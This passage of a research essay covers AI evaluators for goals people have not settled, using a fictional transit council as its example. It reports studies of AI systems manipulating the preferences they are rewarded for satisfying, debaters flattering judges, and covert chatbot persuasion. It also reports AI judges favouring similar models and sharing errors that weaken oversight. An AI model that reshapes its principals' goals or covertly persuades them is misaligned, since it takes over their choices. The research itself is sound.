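Such thinking might involve comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases and adjusting both until they fit together, a state the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want in common if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. On this view, an evaluator should judge the bus plans by the standard the council would hold after studying every map and hearing from every neighbourhood.

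Fourati and colleagues first answer that such predictions are very hard, because even small uncertainties add up over a long process. In their simplest model, a person has two possible targets and switches between them with a small probability in each round. If that probability is 5 percent, a prediction for a single round is right 95 percent of the time, but the chance of predicting 20 rounds in a row correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Over 100 rounds, it is about 0.6 percent.

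But an evaluator may need to predict only the final target rather than every round, and it can do that correctly even if it is wrong about how the council got there. In this model, the final target is the same as the starting one if the number of switches is even. The chance of that after 20 rounds is (1 + 0.9²⁰) ÷ 2, or about 56 percent, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

That result assumes people can switch back and forth forever. Suppose instead that the council starts by favouring ridership, and in each round has a 20 percent chance of discovering a decisive reason to favour coverage, which it then never forgets. The evaluator can't tell when the council will find this reason, but the council will almost certainly have found it after 20 rounds.

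| How the target changes | Best guess at all 20 rounds is right | Best guess at the endpoint is right |
|---|---|---|
| Switches back and forth, with a 5% chance each round | 36% | 56% |
| Switches once and stays, with a 20% chance each round | 20% | 99% |

So the criteria people end up with may still be predictable even if the way they reach them isn't. It matters more whether careful reflection tends to lead to the same criteria, and we can't tell that from the arithmetic.

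Fourati and colleagues also point out that reflection may never settle, in which case there is no endpoint to predict. People may also stop changing their target and still be unhappy with it. Both possibilities make things difficult for the council as well as the evaluator. If the budget is due in June, the council will have to vote using whatever standard it holds then.

They next argue that a person may reject a result even if the evaluator perfectly predicts what that person would come to prefer. Suppose someone asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. The AI correctly predicts that, after looking at many pictures, this person would come to prefer a cosy neighbourhood café, so it draws one straight away. The person may reject it because they haven't made the comparisons that would have changed their mind.

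This is a good reason not to impose a predicted target on anyone, but a weaker reason to think the forecast would be useless for evaluation. A perfect election forecast would not make the predicted winner mayor, and the council could likewise refuse to be bound by a forecast of its own opinion. But if the council would come to prefer plan B after learning more, it is useful to know that now.

The AI could also explain why the café is the better choice, and the person might agree within a minute. Fourati and colleagues reply that the explanation formed the target, so the person still took part, only more briefly. This reply preserves their claim that people must take part but makes it much weaker, since one short conversation is now enough. Forming the target this way also gives the AI a good deal of influence, because a different explanation might have persuaded the person to want something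 else.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing how well today's models could do this reflecting themselves. Several of Anthropic's Claude models repeatedly revised a rubric for grading reports on their own. The original rubric passed 35 of 36 correct reports, but Claude Opus's revised version passed only 2 in one run and 4 in another. The version from Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, did better but still failed 13 of the 36. The models kept adding requirements that reports recommend fixes for the problems they described, which a correct report didn't have to do.

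Tests written by a model did not reveal the mistake. In a related attempt to repair a poor rubric, a model wrote 72 sample reports and labeled which should pass. The judge's verdicts matched those labels on at least 71 reports in every round, but the rubric still failed about 94 percent of the reports that were actually correct. The model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard. The researchers could see the error only because they had correct labels, which don't exist for an unsettled goal. The models were used to improve a rubric, not to predict how a person's views would develop, so a model built for prediction might do better.

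Even with a perfect predictor of what the council would want after reflection, someone has to decide how long the imagined council deliberates, which plans it sees and whom it hears from first. These choices don't matter if every reasonable procedure leads to the same standard. But suppose the council would end up favouring coverage if it heard from residents first, and ridership if it heard from its engineers first. Then there are two answers to what it would want after reflection, and an evaluator that reports only one of them has chosen which group the council hears from first.

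## Can AI evaluators help people form a goal without choosing it for them?

An evaluator doesn't have to predict the council's conclusions if it can help the council reach them. This is probably the best reply to the objection that an evaluator needs a goal its principal has not yet formed. If the evaluator asks whether a stop with one bus a day should count as coverage, and the council says no, the council has settled part of its standard.

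Researchers have tried this with interviews, debates and group mediation. But a conversation that helps people work out a goal can also push them towards a particular one.

### Interviewing the principal

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a short description of the decision and the conversation so far, then writes a question.
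2. The person answers freely, and the model uses the answer to write its next question.
3. After five minutes, the model reads the transcript and predicts how the person would judge a set of new cases.
4. The person judges the same cases, and the researchers compare the answers with the predictions.

Some interviews used borderline cases, others used yes-or-no questions, and others open-ended questions. A borderline case for the council might be a route that carries six passengers a day, all of them to a dialysis clinic.

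The experiment involved 388 people and covered which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Interviews improved the model's predictions on all three topics, although for email addresses only the borderline cases made a statistically significant difference. Interviews also worked better in most comparisons than asking people to write a paragraph about their preferences. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

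Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed what people wanted. People who had been interviewed judged the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. That is reassuring, but the check compared groups, so it would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. The conversations were also short, and the model had no reason to favour any answer.

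The study can't show that an interview helps people form a preference, because it treats each person's preferences as a fixed function for the model to discover. An interviewer would get the same score whether it discovered a person's preference or created it during the interview.

### Hearing both sides

Interviews show what people think now. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, wanted the answer people would give in reflective equilibrium, with their ignorance and biases removed. They suggested that developers could ask people which option they prefer "in light of argument S" instead of just asking "Do you prefer A or B?" Debate is a way to find the best S.

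In one version of the vacation debate, one AI objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. That reply is a claim about the judge's own values. A judge who had never compared the two might agree, disagree or realise that it depends on how hot. Similarly, an AI arguing for plan B might tell council members that they have always protected residents who can't drive, and the members would have to decide whether they stand by that.

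Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to change could end up less biased, while one who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed could end up worse. Their intuition was that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it.

They gave designing the best transit system as an example of a task too large for one person's mind, and assumed that such questions still have right answers. But they also doubted that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and expected some disagreements to remain however much people reflected. In those cases, they thought an AI could usually default to doing nothing or asking people to deliberate further. For the council, doing nothing means keeping the current bus network, which already favours some residents over others.

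Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, but in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They first identified which side each of four language models favoured. Then they described a judge who would probably take the other side and asked the model to choose a position to defend. For example, when a model favoured duty over retribution, they described the judge as vindictive.

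The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but rarely switched when the researchers didn't describe the judge. An AI that knew the councillors' voting records might therefore choose to argue for the side they already leaned towards, and the council would learn little. Assigning the sides in advance prevents this.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage. The study also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured from the start. This effect is harder to deal with, because the evaluators' own values could affect which plan wins even with assigned sides and equal turns.

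The judge in these debates was another language model, which the researchers told to be objective. They never had it play the characters they had described to the debaters, so the study doesn't show whether flattering a judge works. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85 percent of the debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior views largely decided the outcome. They used no human judges, so we don't yet know whether such debates help people reflect on their values.

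### Drafting a statement for a group

A council's members also have to agree with one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. The AI drafts a statement it predicts the whole group will endorse, the members criticise the draft, and the AI revises it.

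The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after the mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions. The revised statements also gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of only reflecting the majority's view.

Michael Henry Tessler said that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", according to Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024). However, the researchers trained it to maximise the group's approval ratings, and a statement can win everyone's approval by containing very little. Every member of the council would endorse "serve residents better", for example. The participants found the AI's statements informative, so vagueness probably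 wasn't the statements' main appeal, but a statement can be informative and popular without indicating whether plan A is better than plan B.

It is also unclear why the groups became less divided. The mediator may have shown people that they already agreed on more than they thought, or its wording may have drawn them together. Few existing experiments can help settle this. The later essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little testing of how well language models support deliberation.

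### When the evaluator gains by changing the goal

A mediator that brings people closer to agreement has probably changed what some of them want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when developers train an AI to satisfy preferences that the AI can change.

In their example, a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals are:

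| Number of steps | AI always shows conspiracy theories | AI never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

Over three or more steps, the AI gets the highest score by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Rewarding the AI for how satisfied Bob is at each moment leads to this outcome even if nobody wants it.

An evaluator trained on the council's satisfaction could have a similar incentive. A council that cares about both ridership and coverage will always be a little disappointed, because every plan sacrifices some of one for the other. It would be easier to please if it cared only about ridership, so the evaluator would earn higher ratings in the long run by talking the members out of caring about coverage.

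Developers could instead use Bob's original preferences throughout, and then the AI would leave him alone. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would make the AI keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. The rule would be a poor one for a council that is still working out its goal, because it would hold the council to whatever it wanted on the first day.

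Using Bob's final preferences is even worse, because converting him then benefits the AI after a single step. Yet common training methods come close to this, since people rate an AI's answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and found that each one either encouraged bad influence or made the AI too cautious. One of their own proposals lets the AI act only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with the AI doing nothing. If the city runs plan C, this rule permits a switch to A or B, because both are better than C whatever weight the council gives to ridership. If the city runs plan B, the rule forbids a switch to A, because a council that favours coverage would object. The rule can eliminate bad options, but it either leaves the hard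 choice open or settles it in favour of the current network.

The mathematics can't determine whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one where Bob is a child who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the others.

### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how they do it. The limits would cover interviews too, since asking about preferences can shape them. An AI would have to meet five conditions:

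- It shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against their long-term goals and values.
- The person should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- The person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- The AI shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

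The conditions work better together than separately. Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of what happened to him, so the second condition alone would not protect him, but the fourth would because he now believes false things.

The third condition is the most direct limit on influence, but it is hard to apply. Take *w*, the weight the council gives to ridership, and suppose the baseline is a council that hears only from its own staff (the figures are again fictional):

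| Meeting | *w* with staff only | *w* with the AI evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

If the limits were 0.10 at any one meeting and 0.25 in total, the evaluator would pass, since the differences add up to 0.20. But plan A wins when *w* is above about 0.56, so the council would choose plan A with the evaluator and plan B without it. A small change in preferences can change the decision when the principal is close to the threshold, as an undecided principal often is. The council makes the decision only once, so nobody could see the staff-only column.

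Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline for others to choose, and acknowledge that their conditions aren't the only reasonable ones. They also note that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

### How far can an AI move people?

Current AI models can be very persuasive when told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

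The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

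The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A council could therefore limit how much each AI writes. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of their critic's arguments for a similar reason.

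Covert persuasion worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. After four ordinary weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to eight weeks with a version that argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

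The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers had picked a topic on which they expected people to be easily persuaded, which makes the result stronger evidence that covert persuasion has a small effect. They conclude that a company wanting to change many minds would have to do it openly, where regulators and customers can respond.

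This is less reassuring for the council. A general chatbot can mention basic income only when the conversation gives it an opening, but an evaluator of bus plans would discuss the disputed subject in every message. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong persuasive effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world. But a council that has commissioned an evaluation will at least read it closely, as participants in a study do.

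People may also resist an AI less than they would a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought the AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

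Requiring the AI to tell the truth solves part of the problem. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. But an evaluator could still steer the council towards plan A by making only accurate statements about long waits and crowded buses and saying little about the residents without a stop.

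All of these studies measure whether people moved towards a position that someone else had chosen, not whether they ended up with a clearer goal. One result suggests that they might not. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, even though the researchers had told the AI to strengthen some of those views. An evaluator might likewise be better at raising doubts among the council than at helping it decide.

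### Target collapse and manipulation

An AI can also narrow a goal without arguing for anything. Fourati and colleagues call it *target collapse* when people settle too early on the options or criteria an AI system has made prominent. If the evaluator describes every plan in terms of trips and coverage, the council may spend months on the trade-off between them and never ask how many jobs people can reach by bus. Other cities that use the same evaluator might settle on the same two measures.

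Kanwal and Tran cite some evidence of a similar effect in creative work, where AI tools improved individual people's work but made the results less diverse as a group. A council has to narrow its goal at some point to choose a plan, but it's hard to say when it has done so too early. One warning sign would be that nobody had seen a plan designed around any other measure.

Fourati and colleagues argue that AI can't help people form goals without influencing them, because every question and example draws attention to something. They call an influence *manipulation* when it steers people while undermining their ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect it. By this definition, a conversation can be openly persuasive without being manipulative, but the covert chatbot in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's study was manipulative because its users couldn't recognise what it was doing.

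In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the political communication researcher Felix Simon (2026) similarly writes that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. On that view, an evaluator that told only the truth might never count as manipulative. Fourati and colleagues' test is broader and would also cover an evaluator that sent the council forty accurate claims ten minutes before a vote, when nobody had time to inspect them.

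Both tests check whether people can object, but Tomaino's experiments suggest that people who could argue with an AI often don't. A council may therefore need someone whose job is to argue with the AI.

### Did the council form its goal or receive it?

Fourati and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether different series of proposals lead people to different standards. Even if it found such an effect, it couldn't show whether the influence was legitimate, because a good argument also changes the standards people settle on.

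A city could learn more from a test that included people without AI. It could randomly divide 300 residents into three groups of 100. One group would work with an AI evaluator that first discussed ridership, another with one that first discussed coverage, and the third with printed maps and timetables.

| Result | Ridership first | Coverage first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order matters | 60 choose plan A | 40 choose plan A | 50 choose plan A |
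| Order doesn't matter, but the AI does | 70 choose plan A | 70 choose plan A | 50 choose plan A |

In the first case, the opening topic alone would have changed the choice of about 20 in every 100 residents, which is hard to justify. The second case is more ambiguous, because the evaluators may have taught people something true about the plans, or they may both have leaned towards plan A. The city could check which facts people had learned and whether those facts explained the difference.

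The council can also test whether its new standard is its own. Members could apply the standard to a fourth plan without the evaluator's help and see whether they agree on the result. They could read a record of which criteria the evaluator raised first, hear the best case against the standard, and vote again a month later. If they can explain, use and defend the standard, it is more likely to be their own.

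Bob could still pass some of these tests, since he would happily defend his new beliefs a month later. That is a reason to consult the earlier council as well. Before the evaluation begins, members could write down which kinds of reasons should change their minds. They might include new facts about who rides the night bus but would leave out how often an AI repeats a point. If they treated the list as binding, however, they could rule out a reason they would later have been glad to hear, which is a mild form of lock-in.

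No goal forms without outside influence. The council listens to its staff, lobbyists, newspapers and angry residents. A human consultant also decides which map to show first. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an AI in education might be a human tutor. For the council, the baseline might be the consultant it would otherwise have hired.

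## How often do AI evaluators share the mistakes of the AI they judge?

An AI evaluator may share the actor's mistakes, because AI models learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's output. A human consultant who checked the bus forecast would bring a different education and different habits. If the actor counts a passenger who changes buses as two trips, an AI evaluator may accept this count and approve the forecast for plan A. The council would have this problem even if it had voted to make maximising ridership its only goal.

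Two systems have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same items more often than their error rates alone would predict. Researchers have measured correlated errors in hundreds of models and tried several ways of reducing them.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study the simplest case, where two AI evaluators read the same claims and accept or reject each one. *False agreement* means that both accept the same false claim. Nobody gets a warning when this happens, because the evaluators agree.

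Suppose one evaluator accepts a fraction p₁ of false claims, the other accepts a fraction p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlation. If the evaluators accept 10 percent and 5 percent of false claims, the possibilities look like this:

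| Correlation (ρ) | False claims that both accept | Share of the better evaluator's mistakes that the other one exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 53% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The highest possible correlation with these error rates is 0.69. At that correlation, the weaker evaluator makes every mistake the better one makes, plus some of its own, so adding it catches none of the mistakes the better one missed. The error rates are the same in every row, so the council couldn't tell which row applied by testing each evaluator separately. A correlation of 0.28 is realistic, since it is one of the averages Gorbett and colleagues measured.

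### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
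|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| A Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a class of students would also tend to pick the most plausible one. But whatever the reason, an evaluator that makes the same mistake as the actor is no use on that question.

Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their developers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

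Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge model overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

### Similar models and lenient judges

Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a similarity measure that corrects for this. It has the same form as Fleiss' kappa, but its chance agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. Take two models that each get 70 percent of four-option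 questions right. By chance, they would both choose the right answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3 percent of the time, for a total of 52 percent. If they agree on 64 percent of questions, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that is 51 percent sure of an answer counts as close to one that is 49 percent sure of it.

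Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer thousands of hard questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models earn better marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers corrected for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

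A large model from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent. Developers often try to avoid favouritism by never letting a model judge its own work, but that doesn't remove a bias towards similar models.

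The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, the mistakes that people find hardest to spot will also be the ones that AI evaluators are most likely to share. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also can't show that similarity causes a judge's leniency. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

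Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by small ones. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before this training, presumably because the small model's labels then contained information the larger model lacked.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Developers often use several AI judges and take a majority vote. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, if the voters vote independently and each is right more than half the time.

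*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, share mistakes when they act as judges. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority view served as the answer key.

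A formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. For k judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

On MNLI, the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

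| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. The nine judges averaged about 67.5 percent accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. But the panel's unanimous answers were less reliable than they appeared. When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

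People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same datasets. That estimate comes from drawing labels at random from the pool of 100 for each item, rather than following the same ten people across items. Random draws break up any habits that particular people share, so a real group might be equivalent to fewer independent votes.

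Rewording the question or reordering the options barely changed the AI judges' independence. When Kohli asked them to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the number of independent votes the panel was worth fell to 1.94.

A larger panel has the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion, such as a 60–30–10 split between three answers, about as well as two to four people picked at random. Using many judges from one model family can be even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for all-Qwen3 juries. At a correlation of 0.95, nine judges provide 1.05 effective votes.

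More sophisticated ways of combining votes recover little of the accuracy lost when judges' errors are correlated. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement. The methods that worked consistently closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. No weighting can produce a right answer that none of the judges gave, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items.

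*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same point about 67 models. A system that selects one model's answer must fail whenever every model fails. On open-ended questions in mathematics and code, all the models failed on the same question 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models suggested.

Choosing a panel's members more carefully helps a little. When Li, Yu and Li replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes, panels of five or seven judges became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The researchers needed the answer key to decide which judges to replace.

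### Reading a model's internal activity

An evaluator's internal activity may contain information that its answer leaves out. Gorbett and colleagues therefore compared two ways of getting a verdict from each of 15 open models. One was to ask the model whether a claim was true. The other was to use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes the claim.

The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same share of claims. When two models answered directly, both accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 9.1 percent for two probes. The probes' errors were at least as correlated (0.28) as those of the direct answers (0.25), but the probes did better because each was more accurate on its own. They had an advantage because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and did not train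 the models this way.

A council could still gain from using probes, because fewer false claims would get past both evaluators. But it couldn't treat the probes' results as independent evidence.

### Choosing an evaluator from another developer

The obvious way to reduce shared mistakes is to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes on models from the same family with pairs on models from different families. They used two kinds of probe, which learn to separate true claims from false ones in different ways.

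| Kind of probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean | False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Using probes from different model families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how many false claims both probes missed. About half of false agreement came from each probe's own error rate, which switching families doesn't necessarily lower. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs, so a developer would learn more by testing a specific pair than by comparing the models' makers.

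Kohli's results are similar. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair.

Using judges from different model families did help in an Amazon study, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). The AI judges checked product labels, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Three judges from different families were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one family given three different sets of instructions. Choosing another developer's model is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the evaluator independent.

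### Using a different kind of judge

Perhaps all these judges share mistakes because they work in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a different design in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. An ordinary AI judge reasons before it answers, whereas a *decision model* writes no text and returns a probability for each permitted answer. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with recent low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the models scored material such as student essays and chatbot replies against the same written criteria, and the researchers compared these scores with human ratings.

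The decision models were often about as accurate as the ordinary judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but the two often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch collected each decision model's most confident mistakes on seven sets of graded criteria. On Jev's mistakes, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. On the Decider's mistakes, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

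A developer can let the decision model settle the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to an ordinary judge. With the low-priced judges, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cutoff in hindsight. A vote among the judges did no better.

The two designs may be more alike than they seem. Perplexity built the Decider by retraining a Qwen language model, partly on examples labelled by a model related to OpenAI's judge. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data.

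Some of the shared mistakes may not be mistakes. On the sets scored by several people, the raters disagreed with one another about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Most of the AI judges also gave lower marks than people did on most sets. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, a better rubric might remove the shared error without changing the judges.

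### Looking for contradictions

A contradiction can expose a shared mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues show evaluators two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." An evaluator that accepts both must have made an error, and if two evaluators each accept both claims, they have made the same error. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

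Suppose two evaluators read 100 pairs of opposite claims about the bus forecast. Both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The council can see these six contradictions without knowing which claims are true, so it knows that the rate of false agreement is at least 6 percent. It can't see the other four shared errors, because in each of those pairs at least one evaluator rejected the true claim and so did not contradict itself.

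In the experiments, the models tended to say yes too often, which made contradictions common. After the results were corrected for this tendency, contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the false agreements between models answering directly, depending on the dataset. For probes, the share was 5 to 77 percent. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the verdicts alone without further assumptions about which claims are true.

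The check for contradictions works worst on capable evaluators, the ones people would most like to use, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong. If two evaluators both wrongly treat a change of bus as the start of a new trip, they will accept "the forecast counts each trip once", reject "the forecast counts some trips twice" and pass the check.

### Giving the evaluators outside evidence

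The remedy with the largest effect is to give the judges something to check the claim against. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made them false by changing a number or a name. Three small models then judged the statements from memory. The analysis covered false statements that a stronger model could recognise.

The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9 percent of the statements with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They unanimously accepted only 3.1 percent of those with a wrong name, but that was 18 times the expected rate. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer would not have caught any of these errors, because the judges had agreed.

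When the same judges received a trusted passage on the subject, they never unanimously accepted a false statement. Comparing a statement with a passage that directly contradicts it is easy, so Zhou and Lin also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims, giving them abstracts of real papers. The judges unanimously accepted ten of these claims without the abstracts and none with them, although their remaining errors were still somewhat correlated.

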